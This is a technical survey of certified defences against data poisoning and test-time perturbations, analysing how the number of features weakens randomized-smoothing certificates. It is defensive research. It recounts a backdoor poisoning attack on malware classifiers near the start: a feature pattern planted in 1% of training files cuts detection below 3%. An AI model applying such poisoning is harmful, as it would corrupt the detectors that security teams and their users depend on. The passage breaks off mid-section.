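# Dimension dependence of certified robustness against data poisoning and feature perturbations

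## What a poisoning certificate promises and where dimension enters it

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data to change what the trained model predicts. Developers scrape training data from the web, buy it or collect it from users, and can rarely check every example. A certified defence is a method of training and predicting that comes with a proof, called a certificate, that a given prediction stays the same under every attack within a stated limit. The size of that limit depends partly on the dimension of the data, which is the number of features that describe each example.

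Security companies train malware classifiers on program files that anyone can submit to threat-intelligence platforms, where a pool of antivirus engines labels them. An attacker can therefore submit files but can't control the labels. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) altered the records of harmless Windows programs by setting 8 of the 2,351 features that the classifier reads to the same chosen values. They put 6,000 such records into a training set of 600,000, or 1%. A LightGBM model (an ensemble of decision trees) learned to link this pattern with harmless software. When malware that a clean model recognised was given the pattern, the poisoned model caught less than 3% of it on average. The poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1%, so a routine test would have missed the attack.

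A certificate for such a classifier applies to one file at a time. It might prove that the prediction for that file would be the same whatever an attacker had done to as many as 50 of the training files. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) treats training and prediction as a single algorithm A, which takes a dataset D and a test input x and returns a label A(D, x). The certificate is a proof that A(D′, x) = A(D, x) for every dataset D′ that the attacker could make from D. With 1,000 training examples and 10 poisoned ones, there are more than 10^30 such datasets, too many to check one by one, so the proof has to come from how the algorithm works.

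If the data in hand may already be poisoned, the certificate also shows that the clean data would have led to the same prediction, provided the attacker stayed within the limit. A certified prediction can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every file harmless is perfectly robust but misses every harmful file. An older kind of guarantee bounds average accuracy, assuming that test data and clean training data come from the same distribution. Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that such a bound gives no assurance about any particular test input.

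### What the attacker may change

Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of features in each, r the number of poisoned examples, and s the number of features the attacker changes in each poisoned example.

The broadest attack models let the attacker insert, remove or replace whole examples. Levine and Feizi count insertions and removals. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the old version is removed and a new one inserted, so a certificate for nine insertions or removals covers only four altered images. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) define replacement directly. The attacker removes up to r examples and inserts the same number of new ones, which can be unrelated to the old. Attack sizes from different papers can therefore differ by a factor of two because of the counting method alone.

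A label-flipping attack changes only the labels. Each example has one label however many features it has, so the size of the attack does not depend on d.

A feature-flipping attack F_s changes up to s features in each poisoned example and leaves the label alone. If the data are black-and-white images, F_1 lets the attacker flip one pixel per poisoned image. F-infinity allows any change to the features, which is the same as setting s equal to d. (The subscript counts features. It has nothing to do with the l-infinity norm.)

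Other models limit how far the features move. Sosnin and colleagues allow up to r examples to change, each by no more than a set distance in a chosen norm. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) sets one limit for the whole dataset, on the l2 norm of the changes to all poisoned examples concatenated into a single vector.

All of these can be trigger-less attacks, in which the attacker changes only the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also changes the test input, as in the malware case, and papers use similar wording for different guarantees against such attacks. Zhang and colleagues require the altered input, after poisoned training, to get the same label as the clean input after clean training. Weber and colleagues require only that the altered input get the same label whether or not the training features contained the attacker's pattern. If the pattern fools even a cleanly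 trained model, Weber and colleagues' guarantee can still hold while Zhang and colleagues' fails. Levine and Feizi note that Weber and colleagues' guarantee covers only attacks that leave the training labels unchanged. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) keeps Zhang and colleagues' stronger comparison and sets separate limits on changes to the training data and the test input, whereas BagFlip assumes the same kind of change to both.

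### Converting between norms

The l0 norm of a change is the number of features changed, the l2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one feature. If an attacker moves all d features of an example by an amount e, the change has l-infinity norm e and l2 norm √(de²) = e√d. The same change to r examples, treated as one vector of rd numbers, has l2 norm e√(rd). If only s features move in each example, the l2 norms are e√s for one example and e√(rs) for all r.

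The following figures are for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each and pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Change to each poisoned image | l0 | l-infinity | l2, one image | l2, 100 images together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Ten pixels by 1 | 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| All pixels by 0.1 | 784 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 28 |
| All pixels by 1 | 784 | 1 | 28 | 280 |

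The two middle rows have nearly the same l2 length but differ greatly in everything else. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a similar scale for colour photographs, in which an l2 length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 grey levels, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. The same length spread evenly over all 150,528 features of a 224-by-224 colour image changes each feature by about two thirds of a grey level.

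For poisoning this means that an l2 limit R on the whole training set covers fewer than R² full-size pixel changes, wherever the attacker puts them. Covering one completely rewritten MNIST image takes a limit of 28, and for the larger colour image it takes 388. Certificates also carry over in one direction only. When features lie between 0 and 1, every F_1 change has an l2 length of at most 1, so an l2 guarantee beyond that length covers it. An F_1 guarantee does not cover a faint change to all the pixels. (Zhang and colleagues treat the two limits as the same when they compare defences, which is a little generous to F_1.)

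### Certified radius, certified accuracy and tightness

The certified radius of a test input is the largest attack size for which the certificate holds. It depends on the attack model, so the same input can have a smaller radius under F-infinity than under F_1. Certified accuracy at a given attack size is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that size. If a classifier gets 930 of 1,000 files right, and 700 of those have a radius of 50 or more, its certified accuracy at 50 poisoned examples is 70%.

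With no poisoned examples and no trigger, certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. In a backdoor attack, certified accuracy can be lower even with zero poisoned examples, because the attacker may still alter the test input. In one test on two MNIST digits, Zhang and colleagues report 97% ordinary accuracy and 81% certified accuracy at zero poisoned examples. Their certificates, like many others, hold with a stated confidence (99.9%) because the researchers estimate the vote shares from a finite number of models, here 1,000. Certificates from partition aggregation hold with certainty.

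A certificate is tight if no larger one can be proved from the same information. The standard example covers changes to the test input only. Cohen and colleagues classify many noisy copies of an input, return the most frequent label, and compute an l2 radius from the vote shares. They prove that, for any change longer than this radius, the majority label flips for some base classifier with exactly those vote shares, so certifying a larger radius would require knowing more about the classifier.

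The classifier in the tightness proof need not be the one in use. The worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attack. If the real model is linear, the certified radius equals the true distance to its boundary. A neural network with the same vote shares may withstand much larger perturbations, but even a tight certificate will not reflect the difference. This gap can be larger in poisoning, where the unknown object is a whole learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues prove tightness in this sense and state that their method treats both the data and the learner as black boxes, so assumptions about either could enlarge the radius.

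Finding the true robustness of one particular learner is much harder. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, put the attack, every training step and the final test into one optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. They applied this to linear models on datasets with 2 to 10 features. On a synthetic set of 100 training points, they could prove the exact answer within an hour for at most five flipped labels. Existing methods that bound training with less computation gave a certified accuracy of 0% in all of these settings. A robust model may therefore get a certified radius of zero because the proof method is too weak.

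### The main families of defence

- Randomized smoothing of the test input takes a majority vote over noisy copies of that input, which protects against changes at test time only.
- Smoothing of the training set, as in RAB, trains many models on differently noised copies of the whole dataset and lets them vote.
- Voting ensembles train each base model on a random sample of the data (bagging) or on a separate part of it (partition aggregation), so that one poisoned example reaches few of the votes.
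- BagFlip combines bagging with random flips of features and labels.
- Feature-partition ensembles show each base model a different group of features, so that one changed feature reaches only one vote.
- Joint certificates combine guarantees for training and for the test input, in recent work with tools from differential privacy, the theory of how much one record can affect a random output.
- Methods that bound training, such as Abstract Gradient Training, follow the range of model parameters that any allowed attack could produce at each step.

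### Four routes from dimension to a weaker guarantee

The norm of the attack matters most where a defence adds noise. Gaussian noise gives a certificate in l2 length that does not depend explicitly on d, but an attacker with an l-infinity limit can change every feature at once, and the l2 length of that change grows with √d. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that changing the noise distribution mostly does not help. If the noise is independent and identically distributed across features, the l-infinity radius it can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Going from 784 features to 150,528, with the noise level and vote shares fixed, cuts the bound by a factor of about 14. Levine and Feizi point to this scaling to explain why noise on a whole training set certifies so little. For a two-digit MNIST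 task with 13,007 images, the largest certificate in RAB's first results was about two pixels.

The number of coordinates open to the attacker can be far below d. Severi and colleagues found that, when the altered Windows programs still had to run, their tool could reliably edit only 17 of the 2,351 features, largely because most of the others were hashes. Adding a thousand features that the attacker can't change would not enlarge the attack, whereas under F-infinity the attacker can use every added feature. Access to more coordinates does make the attack stronger. With 1% of the training data poisoned, a neural network still detected 5.05% of the malware marked with a 32-feature pattern, but only 0.75% with a 128-feature pattern. A bagging certificate counts a poisoned example once, however much of it has changed. Its radius therefore doesn't depend on s or d, but the defence also gains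 nothing when the attacker can alter only a single pixel.

Computing the certificate can itself be an obstacle. The exact calculation for BagFlip takes time polynomial in d, and on MNIST Zhang and colleagues needed 85 hours to prepare its lookup table, against 16 seconds for plain bagging. An approximation cut the 85 hours to 2 but gave a slightly smaller guarantee. They estimated that an earlier method, which flips features throughout the training set, would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory on full MNIST, though mainly because of the number of training examples. These demands don't make the model less robust, but they force the defender to accept a looser bound or a smaller problem.

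Certificates also depend on the accuracy of the base models, since no certificate can be large when the votes disagree. A defender could restore the l-infinity radius by increasing Gaussian noise in proportion to √d, but features that run from 0 to 1 can take only limited noise before accuracy suffers. Kumar and colleagues give the same warning about uniform noise. Voting ensembles leave each model with less training data. In the BagFlip experiments, each MNIST model saw a bag of 100 images out of 60,000. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that this limitation is unavoidable. If the best learner needs 500 clean examples to get an input right, then no defence with 50,000 training examples should tolerate more than on the order of 100 poisoned ones, and if it needs 5,000, the figure drops to the order of 10. They prove this for several simple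 tasks and leave the constant factors open. Under this conjecture, a larger d reduces robustness only when the extra features make the task harder to learn, and informative features can make it easier.

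## Noise on the test input and the certified radius

Randomized smoothing of the test input came first, and RAB later applied the same formula to the training set. The effect of dimension is easier to see in the test-input version because the attacker can change only the d numbers in the input. The defender starts with an ordinary trained classifier, the base model, and doesn't need to know its internals.

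1. The defender makes many copies of the test input and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every copy.
2. The base model labels each copy.
3. The most frequent label becomes the prediction. Its share of the votes is p1, and the runner-up's share is p2.
4. Because the sample is finite, the defender replaces p1 with a cautious lower estimate and p2 with a cautious upper one, and converts them into a certified radius.

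A typical setup uses 100 noisy copies of the input to identify the leading label and a fresh batch of 100,000 to estimate the vote shares. The shares can't change abruptly as the input changes, because the distribution of noisy copies around the altered input overlaps with the distribution around the original.

### The worst base model with the same votes

Suppose the attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. The defender knows that the leading label won a share p1 around x, and wants to know the smallest share it could have around x + δ. Since the base model is a black box, the defender has to consider every way of dividing the input space between labels that would give the leading label a share p1 around x.

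The worst division gives the leading label the points that are likely under noise around x and unlikely under noise around x + δ. Points are assigned to the label in decreasing order of the ratio of the first probability density to the second, until their total probability under noise around x reaches p1. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about hypothesis tests, proves that no other division leaves the label with a smaller share at x + δ.

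For Gaussian noise, the ratio at a point z is exp((‖δ‖² − 2δ·(z − x)) / 2σ²), where ‖δ‖ is the l2 length of the change. For a given δ, the ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst division therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the other d − 1 directions can be ignored.

What remains is one-dimensional. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p1) from x. Moving the input towards it by ‖δ‖ reduces the leading label's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p1) − ‖δ‖/σ) at worst. By the same argument the runner-up's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p2) + ‖δ‖/σ). The leader stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖ is below

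R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)).

This is the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved tight. In practice most researchers set p2 to 1 − p1, its largest possible value, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p1). *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces another proof, which bounds the slope of the vote share. Where the share is p, its slope, with distance measured in units of σ, is at most the height of the Gaussian curve at Φ⁻¹(p). Using this bound to calculate the smallest distance at which the two labels could tie gives the same R.

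The number of features appears nowhere in the formula, but the l-infinity radius is R/√d, since an l-infinity attacker can move every feature at once. With σ = 0.5 and p1 = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p1) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. For three standard image sets (CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in 10 classes, ImageNet larger ones in 1,000 classes) this gives:

| Data | d | l2 radius | l-infinity radius | The same in grey levels out of 255 |
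|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1.16 | 0.042 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.16 | 0.021 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1.16 | 0.003 | 0.8 |

An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so the smallest change an attacker could make to every pixel at once is one level per pixel. On ImageNet, the certificate doesn't cover that change.

More votes won't close this gap. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower estimate of p1 at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would require about 24 million copies that all agree. Matching the MNIST figure of 0.042 on ImageNet requires a radius of 16.1 in l2 norm, or 32σ at σ = 0.5, which no feasible number of copies could certify. The defender would instead have to raise σ to about 6.9, on features that range from 0 to 1, and still get 99% of the votes right.

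### Why other noise does not rescue the l-infinity radius

Kumar and colleagues proved their limit for independent, identically distributed noise with a short argument about sums. They measure the attack in an l_p norm, which adds the p-th powers of the changes and takes the p-th root. The l2 norm is the case p = 2, and the l-infinity norm is the limit as p grows.

Take a base model that looks only at the sum of all the noisy features and returns the leading label if the sum is below some threshold. The noise terms partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, where σ is the standard deviation for one feature. Now let the attacker add the same amount e to every feature. These changes don't cancel, and the sum moves by de. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, a threshold that produces the observed vote shares sits at most cσ√d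 from the centre, for some number c that depends only on p1 and p2. An attacker who chooses e slightly above cσ/√d therefore gets past it. The l_p length of that change is e × d^(1/p), which comes to

cσ / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

A certificate that relies only on vote shares can't exceed this length, because the sum-based model has the same vote shares and changes its label at that distance. For p = 2 the exponent is zero, so the ceiling doesn't depend on d. For p > 2 the ceiling falls as d grows. From 784 to 150,528 features, it drops by a factor of 2.4 for p = 3 and 3.7 for p = 4, compared with a factor of 14 for the l-infinity norm.

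If the noise is symmetric and p2 = 1 − p1, Chebyshev's inequality gives c = 1/√(2(1 − p1)), or 7.1 at p1 = 0.99. Gaussian noise reaches 2.33, so other noise of this kind could improve the radius at most about threefold at that vote share, whatever d is. The gap widens as p1 approaches 1, mostly because Chebyshev's inequality is loose for rare events. Kumar and colleagues derive a tighter bound for the generalised Gaussian family, in which the density for each feature falls off as the exponential of some power of the noise. Within that family, Gaussian noise is the best choice up to a constant factor for every p ≥ 2.

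Uniform noise does worse than Gaussian noise. If each feature's noise is uniform between −b and b, Kumar and colleagues' ceiling on the certified lp radius falls as 1/d^(1 − 1/p). This happens because the noise never falls outside a cube around the input. If every feature shifts by e, the old and new cubes share only a fraction (1 − e/2b)^d of their volume. Once that fraction is below one half, which happens at e ≈ 1.39b/d, a base model could give one label everywhere inside the old cube and another everywhere outside it, and the second label would win the vote at the shifted input. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per feature (b = 0.87), the l-infinity radius at d = 784 is at most 0.0015 even if every vote agrees, compared with 0.042 for Gaussian noise with a 99% vote. The l2 radius also falls, in proportion to 1/√d, so the l2 formula's independence from d is specific to Gaussian noise and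 does not hold for smoothing in general.

For noise uniform on an l1 ball (all points whose absolute features add up to at most b), the ceiling falls as 1/d whatever the norm, since moving a single feature by 1.39b/d halves the overlap. This is partly because, at a fixed b, the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of about 1.4b/d. If a defender enlarged the ball in proportion to d, the noise per feature would stay constant and this ceiling would stop falling.

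Kumar and colleagues assume independent noise, which leaves open whether noise that is correlated between features could avoid the dependence on dimension. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop that assumption in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify l-infinity Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. For p above 2 and a given gap between the top two vote shares, they prove that any noise that protects every possible base model to an l_p radius ε must have a variance of at least order d^(1 − 2/p) × ε² on 99% of the features. In the l-infinity case, the standard deviation has to grow as ε√d, as with Gaussian noise. They conclude that when pixel values are bounded, the noise eventually overwhelms the image as d grows.

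### Whether real images behave this way

Such a ceiling holds for fixed vote shares and a fixed σ. A larger image contains more information, so the top class might win a larger share of the votes, or the base model might tolerate a larger σ, and either would offset the loss. Kumar and colleagues tested smoothing on CIFAR-10 at three image resolutions, and the results supported their theory.

The average certified l-infinity radius also shrinks with dimension across datasets. With standard smoothing and base models trained on noisy images, Xia and colleagues report an average l2 radius of 0.43 on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, and of 0.54 and 0.73 at σ = 0.5. ImageNet has 49 times as many features as CIFAR-10. Dividing the l2 radii at σ = 0.5 by √d gives an average l-infinity radius of 0.0097 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0019 on ImageNet. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang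 and colleagues, 2022) likewise observes that the correct label's vote share is almost constant across datasets, which gives a constant l2 radius and an l-infinity radius that shrinks as dimension grows.

Cohen and colleagues had been more hopeful. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), they argued that larger images let the defender increase the noise, and with it the radius. This works perfectly when an image's width and height are doubled by copying each pixel into a two-by-two block. A model can average each block back into one pixel, which halves the noise, so its votes at σ = 1 match the original model's at σ = 0.5. The l2 radius therefore doubles, and the l-infinity radius stays the same despite the extra dimensions.

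Real photographs seem to be far from this case. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered ordinary accuracy by 9.8 percentage points on both CIFAR-10 (76.2% to 66.4%) and ImageNet (67.0% to 57.2%). If ImageNet's additional pixels were copies, it would have tolerated seven times as much noise as CIFAR-10. The comparison isn't clean, since telling 1,000 classes apart is harder than telling 10 apart and the networks differ, but it shows little sign of the growth in σ that a constant l-infinity radius requires.

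Kumar and colleagues suggested choosing the noise separately for each input, so that images far from any decision boundary could get more. Súkeník et al. (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, found that high dimension also limits this approach, because the noise level can change only slowly from one input to the next. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise vectors all have nearly the same length, close to σ√d, with a spread of only about 0.7σ. On ImageNet, two noise levels that differ by 1% produce lengths that differ by 3.9σ, more than five times the spread. A worst-case base model could use the length alone to distinguish two neighbouring inputs and label them differently. Súkeník et al. also found that earlier methods of this type had ignored the problem and produced invalid certificates.

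### Whether the l2 guarantee weakens too

Later papers often say that the l2 radius falls with dimension as well, which seems to contradict the formula. The claim goes back to Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, who studied all continuous noise distributions that are symmetric about the origin, a much wider family than Kumar and colleagues covered. They use the same strategy of exhibiting a bad base model with the right vote share. In this case the model's decision region is a sector of a d-dimensional ball, and a short shift moves most of the noise out of it. The resulting ceiling on the l2 radius is

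(5/√d) × L,

where L is the length that a noise vector stays below with probability p1 (strictly, p1 divided by 1 − 0.0000005, a tiny correction).

The factor 5/√d falls with dimension, but L doesn't stay put. A Gaussian noise vector has d coordinates of typical size σ, so L is about σ√d. The two square roots cancel and leave a ceiling near 5σ. It falls only if the defender holds the total length of the noise constant as d grows, which means shrinking σ as 1/√d. For p1 = 0.99:

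| d | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Gaussian radius at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 1/√d | Gaussian radius at σ = 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 2.65 | 1.16 | 0.19 | 0.083 |
| 3,072 | 2.57 | 1.16 | 0.093 | 0.042 |
| 150,528 | 2.51 | 1.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Wu and colleagues' abstract fits this reading. It refers to bounds with "a constant multiplier" of order 1/√d, which describes the factor in front of L and not the whole expression. Their poster states that the radius scales as 1/√d, but its plot uses σ = 1/√d. Xia and colleagues use the same setting for their plot of the ceiling, while their abstract presents the 1/√d decline of the l2 radius as a general fact about smoothing. Li and colleagues instead state that the standard certificate gives an l2 radius independent of dimension, which is correct at a fixed σ, the way nearly everyone runs the method. The average radii from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet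 are consistent with this, since the l2 radius was slightly larger on ImageNet, whose images have more features.

For spherically symmetric noise and ℓp norms with p above 2, Wu and colleagues bound the certified radius by 5L/d^(1 − 1/p). As a further check, substituting L ≈ σ√d gives 5σ/d^(1/2 − 1/p), the same rate that Kumar and colleagues found by summing the noise.

Fixing the total noise can still be natural for some data. If a defender rescales every example to length 1, the typical feature shrinks as 1/√d, and noise of constant size per feature would become many times longer than the example as d grows. Whether the l2 guarantee suffers then depends on the model's accuracy, specifically how well it can detect a faint signal spread over many noisy features, rather than on the certificate.

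### What larger noise does to the decision regions

The l2 radius grows in proportion to σ, so the defender wants as much noise as accuracy allows. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2021) shows that noise lowers accuracy unevenly across classes. If one class occupies a bounded region surrounded by other classes, many noisy copies of an input near the region's edge fall outside it. The class then loses the vote near the edge, so its region shrinks and, with enough noise, disappears.

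In higher dimensions, this happens at a smaller σ. If the region is a ball, its class loses the vote even at the centre once the typical noise length σ√d exceeds the ball's radius. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, that length is 27.7, half the distance between opposite corners of the feature space (55.4). Real decision regions aren't balls, and Mohapatra and colleagues also analyse regions that are open on one side, which shrink too as σ grows.

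They measured the effect on CIFAR-10, using base models trained on images with the same noise. The fourth column gives the average radius with misclassified images counted as zero, and the last column gives the average without those images.

| σ | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class | Average l2 radius, all images | Average l2 radius, correct images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
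| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The average radius over all images peaks between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 and then declines, but the average over only the correctly classified images keeps rising with σ. At σ = 1 the smoothed classifier recognised about 22% of the cats and 68% of the ships. The analogous failure in a smoothed malware classifier would be to stop detecting a rare family of malicious programs entirely, regardless of the certificates for other files.

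Training the base model on noisy images helps a lot. Without it, more than three quarters of the classes in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had zero accuracy at σ = 0.5. Wu and colleagues also give reasons why noisy training can ease the limits in practice. But it doesn't remove the bias, because it trains the model to label single noisy copies rather than for the majority vote over many copies. In a small constructed example with data scaled from 0 to 1, Mohapatra and colleagues find that noisy training itself makes the model heavily favour one class once σ reaches about 0.7.

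### Smoothing two halves of the input

Xia and colleagues' remedy, dual randomized smoothing, splits the image into two smaller images and smooths each separately. In every block of two by two pixels, one half takes the two pixels on one diagonal and the other half takes the remaining two. Each half gets its own noise and its own base model, and the prediction is the label with the highest average vote share. If the leading label has shares pa and pb in the two halves, the certified l2 radius is

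R = (σ/√2) × (Φ⁻¹(pa) + Φ⁻¹(pb)).

To overturn the prediction, an attacker has to bring the average of the two shares down to one half. By the earlier one-dimensional argument, the lengths of the changes to the two halves must add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(pa) + Φ⁻¹(pb)). The halves have no pixels in common, so the length of the whole change is the square root of the sum of the two squared lengths. For a given sum, it is smallest when the two lengths are equal, which gives the factor 1/√2.

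If the votes on each half of the image are as confident as they would be on the whole image, the radius is √2 times the standard one, or 1.64 instead of 1.16 at σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote. Xia and colleagues justify this crucial assumption by the redundancy of neighbouring pixels. When the whole image gets 99%, each half needs more than 95% for the radius to improve. A linear model whose evidence is spread evenly over both halves gets exactly the same radius either way, and it can't do better because the standard certificate already equals its true distance to the boundary. The gain has to come from base models that vote better on the halves than such a model would.

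In CIFAR-10 experiments that used a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) to remove the noise before classification, certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 rose from 57.8% to 67.9%. With ordinary noisy training, it rose from 42.4% to 50.2%. On ImageNet, the gains at the same radius were between 3.6 and 7.2 percentage points, measured on every hundredth test image. Much of the improvement comes from using less noise. The best results at small radii were for σ of 0.18 and 0.36, roughly the standard values divided by √2.

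In Xia and colleagues' results, standard smoothing certifies none of the images at a radius of 2.0, while the dual version certifies up to 21% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on ImageNet. But with 100,000 copies and σ no larger than 0.5, the standard method can certify a radius of at most 1.9, even if every vote agrees. The dual method's limit is √2 times higher, at 2.7. A larger σ would have given standard smoothing a non-zero score at 2.0. The dual method also runs its base models twice as often, 100,000 times for each half.

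This is a limited answer to the curse of dimensionality. Xia and colleagues express the improvement as a ceiling that falls as 1/√m₁ + 1/√m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of features in the two halves. With equal halves, the sum is about 2.8/√d, so only the constant improves, not the rate. At a fixed σ, the l2 ceiling rises from about 5σ to about 7σ at every d, and the l-infinity radius still shrinks as 1/√d. Splitting into more parts might help more, but with three or more parts the search for the attacker's best strategy is not convex, and Xia and colleagues have no reliable way to solve it.

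### Sampling from a second noise distribution

Kumar and colleagues' ceiling, like Wu and colleagues', applies to certificates that use only the vote shares under one noise distribution. Additional information about the base model could rule out the worst cases in these proofs, an idea that *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) explores in theory. Li and colleagues' double sampling gets such information from a second vote, for example under the same kind of noise restricted to shorter vectors.

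The second vote helps because the flat boundary from the Neyman-Pearson argument passes close to the input. With a vote share of 60%, it lies 0.25σ away, and a model with such a boundary would make many mistakes even on short noise vectors. If the second vote shows no mistakes on the shorter vectors, the base model can't have that boundary. The defender then looks for the worst model consistent with both votes, which is a harder optimisation problem. Li and colleagues reduce it to two binary searches with one-dimensional numerical integration, so the computation needed for this step hardly depends on the size of the input or the model.

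Their main theorem assumes concentration, meaning that the base model makes no mistakes on the shortest noise vectors, which make up some fixed share of the total. When d is large enough, the l2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d, and the l-infinity radius is at least 0.02σ, which does not depend on d. At σ = 0.5 and d = 150,528, the guaranteed l2 radius would be 3.9, compared with 1.16 for the standard certificate at a 99% vote. With fewer than about 13,500 features, the theorem guarantees a smaller radius than that standard certificate, though the method may certify more than the theorem guarantees. If the features have a bounded range, the l2 radius cannot grow faster than √d, because the l-infinity radius would eventually exceed that range.

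The shape of the noise also matters. Li and colleagues prove that no certification method can reach a radius proportional to √d with standard Gaussian noise. They use a variant in which the length of the noise vector varies widely but its average squared length stays the same. On ImageNet, the squared length of their noise has a spread of 50% around its mean, compared with 0.4% for standard Gaussian noise. Their method doesn't conflict with the earlier ceilings, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem applies only to noise that is independent across features, and Wu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover methods with a second vote.

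Concentration is a strong assumption, and a finite sample can't confirm it. Li and colleagues found that a well-trained ImageNet model may satisfy it for a significant portion of inputs. Even if the model classifies all 100,000 noisy copies correctly, we can conclude only that its error rate on short noise is below 7 in 100,000, and the certificate must allow for the worst-case model within that limit. In their simulations, sampling error quickly suppressed the growth with √d. The method still certified larger radii than standard smoothing on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 100,000 copies, and the radii continued to grow with 200,000 to 800,000. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where concentration is less pronounced, a second distribution with the same shape and a smaller σ worked better than one restricted to short vectors.

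*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (Shu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) varies the noise further by changing the power of the length in the exponent of its density, which is 2 for Gaussian noise. For standard smoothing this makes almost no difference, because in high dimensions the radius converges to the Gaussian formula whatever the power. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' finding that new noise shapes gain little when the certificate uses a single vote. For double sampling the power matters, and the best choice depends on the base model. Smaller powers improve the constant in front of √d if concentration holds almost completely. For real classifiers that satisfy it only roughly, larger powers certify more, and on ImageNet they raised certified accuracy by up to 6.4 percentage points over Li and colleagues' version.

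## Noise on the whole training set

The proof behind randomized smoothing holds for any function. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, pointed out that this function can be the whole process of training and prediction, not just a trained classifier. With the test input fixed, the function takes n × d feature values, or 47 million for all of MNIST. If nearly all the models trained on noisy copies of these values predict the same label for the test input, no small change to the training set can change the majority prediction.

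Each vote requires a complete training run, whereas test-input smoothing needed only one pass through a trained network. Researchers therefore use hundreds or thousands of votes instead of 100,000.

### How RAB works

RAB puts Gaussian noise on the training features and leaves the labels alone.

1. The defender makes T copies of the training set and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every example in each copy.
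2. The defender trains one model on each copy.
3. For each model, the defender computes a hash of the saved model file (a short code that looks random but is always the same for the same file). The hash seeds a random number generator, which produces one noise vector the size of a test input. The defender stores this vector with the model.
4. At test time, each model labels the test input plus its own stored vector. The most frequent label becomes the prediction, and the defender converts the votes into cautious estimates p1 and p2 as before.

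The third step improves accuracy, because the models were trained only on noisy examples and do badly on clean ones. The proof still holds because it covers any model, and the stored vector, as a fixed function of the trained model, counts as part of that model. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Weber and colleagues report certified accuracy at small radii of around 20% without the stored noise and around 80% with it.

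Let δ₁, …, δₙ be the attacker's changes to the features of the n examples. The prediction is safe if

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)).

The right-hand side is the radius from test-input smoothing. The left-hand side is the l2 length of all the changes combined into one vector. The flat-boundary argument still applies, except that it now ignores nd − 1 directions instead of d − 1. The vote shares come from models trained on the data the defender has, poisoned or not, so the defender doesn't need a clean copy.

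If the attacker adds one pattern δ to r examples, the left-hand side becomes √r × ‖δ‖, and the limit on the pattern is

‖δ‖ < (σ/(2√r)) × (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)).

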